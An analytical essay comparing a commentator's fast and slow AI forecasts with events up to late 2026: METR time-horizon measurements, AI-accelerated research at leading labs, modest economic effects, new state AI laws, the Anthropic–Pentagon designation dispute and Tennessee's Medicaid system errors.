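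The two teams agree that alignment is unsolved and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They want developers to be more open about their safety measures and independent auditors to test models during and after training. Both would also consider a secret, rapid jump in capability dangerous, though they disagree about whether one is coming.

Both sides agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would be anything but normal, and Kapoor and Narayanan say their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. But the AI 2027 team thinks this is more likely than not, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. So Rothman's two paths stay close for the next few years and diverge later. A legislator can therefore support audits and incident reports without choosing between them.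 Rising benchmark scores can't settle which forecast is right, because both teams expected them. At the end of their joint article, the two teams are still working together on measures that might.

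## How his expectations compare with events to December 2026

Rothman described his fast and slow futures in a radio interview twenty months before December 2026. He gave no odds on either and spent much of the interview urging people to act, so later events can't simply prove him right or wrong.

Some of his claims were conditional. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would make his fast scenario, dated to 2026 or 2027, relevant. He said people would then have little chance to intervene, which would be wrong if lawmakers still kept pace. He also expected slow progress to give people time to weigh in. That would be wrong if years passed and they still couldn't get limits adopted.

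His warnings about robot armies, sentencing and Medicaid had no dates, so the lack of a case so far proves little. A documented case supports a warning, but it shows foresight only if it began after April 2025. His recommendations can't be true or false, but they assumed that people hadn't tried to set limits on AI and that they could do so if they tried.

### How fast AI has improved

The best-known measure of speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and measures each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which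 that chance is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works alone, since agents usually finish several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do any two hours of a professional's job. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can check most of the answers, and the people METR timed were new to them, much as a new employee would be. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

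In March 2025, the month before Rothman's broadcast, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the best horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the best models would have reached about six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they reached as much as 27 hours, and now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

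The 27-hour figure is the less certain of the two. METR had warned that its old tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the new estimate depends on newer and harder ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and an error that size would put the 27-hour figure between about 12 and 62 hours. Rothman's fast future depends mainly on the rate of change, which the reanalysis altered little.

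The kind of work that is improving also matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are harder to train for than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model when it is right.

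### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher that needs only supervision.

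The strongest evidence that this kind of help speeds up progress comes from a METR study of Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports the study's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

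Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Better algorithms are only part of progress, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times the labour. She admits this estimate could be well off. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

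Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment, although METR is itself uncertain and acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

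Even so, the finding reversed the AI 2027 team's earlier move towards later dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November 2026 that if METR is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their original story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They now all expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI systems will become good enough at research during 2027 for a company to prefer them to the best human team.

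Data from OpenAI point to a slower pace. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, and fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models (inference). Finishing just under half of those research tasks suggests a horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own work, roughly a tenth of METR's top figure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also compares horizons, but at 80 percent reliability, and finds that those estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those from Google's.

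Naam is right that benchmarks favour tidy problems. But an 80 percent threshold is strict for everyday work, because some of the jobs people give an agent may be impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. His figures are also little help in judging Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data. The safest conclusion is that AI now does a lot of AI research at the leading companies, under human direction, and has probably sped up progress at one of them. This is enough to make Rothman's fast scenario a real possibility, with about a year left in the period he named.

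### The slower economy

Outside the labs, the effects are much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model and estimated that data center construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went to imports, which don't add to GDP. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 percent.

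These figures measure what companies spend on building AI, and would look much the same if nobody found a use for it. Productivity is a better test of whether AI is changing how people work. Furman thinks he sees early productivity gains, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and left them out of the simulation. He also cautions that his estimates come from a single model.

Federal Reserve staff reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finding small, mixed effects on jobs and small effects on productivity. Adoption was growing quickly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* measures productivity without the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. On that measure, productivity grew 0.07 percent in the year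 to early 2026, while ordinary output per hour grew about 2.5 percent. The Federal Reserve economists did most of their analysis in June, and the CSIS figures end earlier, so neither work provides much evidence about the models that companies released in the autumn.

Rothman treated fast and slow progress as alternatives, but so far AI has moved quickly inside a few companies and slowly almost everywhere else. This makes his advice harder to apply, because people whose jobs have barely changed may feel they have plenty of time, while the systems they would want to regulate improve every few months.

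### What governments and voters did

Rothman's claim to Remnick that people hadn't tried to make their voices heard was too strong even in April 2025. California's legislature had passed a safety bill for the largest AI models the year before, though the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act was already in force, and its bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, had applied since February. Those bans are close to the boundaries Rothman wanted people to write into law.

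American states have done much more since then. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report such incidents, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

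All three laws are binding, and they show that people had more influence than Remnick suggested. But they mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing, whereas Rothman had asked for limits on what AI may do. The laws also support his worry about slow legislatures. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. If METR's doubling time holds, time horizons will grow almost thirtyfold in that time.

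The main new federal commitments are voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the auditors will start without them. A company that breaks its promise may face embarrassment or political pressure, but the Accord gives nobody the power to fine it.

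Rothman's proposal to protect children from computers posing as adults has come closest to becoming law. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or encouraging sexual conduct. Families can sue if a violation harms them. The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children.

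Voters also acted directly, as Rothman had hoped when he pointed to his school district's debate about phones. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). A binding measure can keep a data center out of a town, but it can't affect what AI does once the company builds somewhere else. Opponents also mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution. The votes are good evidence that people have some power over the industry, but weaker evidence that they can decide how others use AI.

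### Weapons and welfare

Since Rothman warned of robot armies, the main public conflict over military AI has been about whether a company may refuse to help build it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

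Courts have disagreed about whether the designations were lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

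The dispute doesn't show that AI has changed the balance of military power, so it doesn't settle Rothman's warning about a robot army. It counts more against his hope that a functional government would step in and set limits, because a company proposed the limits and the government punished it for doing so. Officials used their authority over how the army fights to keep their options open, and the public had little say either way. One can still reasonably argue that elected officials, not a private supplier, should have that authority.

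His warning about Medicaid had already come true when he gave it. In 2019 Tennessee introduced TennCare Connect, a computer system that helps decide who qualifies for the state's Medicaid programme. People who had lost their coverage sued the following year in a case now called *A.M.C. v. Smith*. In August 2024 a federal judge, Waverly Crenshaw, ruled that the state had acted unlawfully. He found that the system often failed to load the right data, assigned people to the wrong households and made incorrect eligibility decisions.

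TennCare Connect runs on fairly ordinary programmed rules, not a large language model. Better AI might have made fewer of these mistakes, but it wouldn't have given the families a quicker way to challenge them. They waited four years for a court to hold the state responsible.
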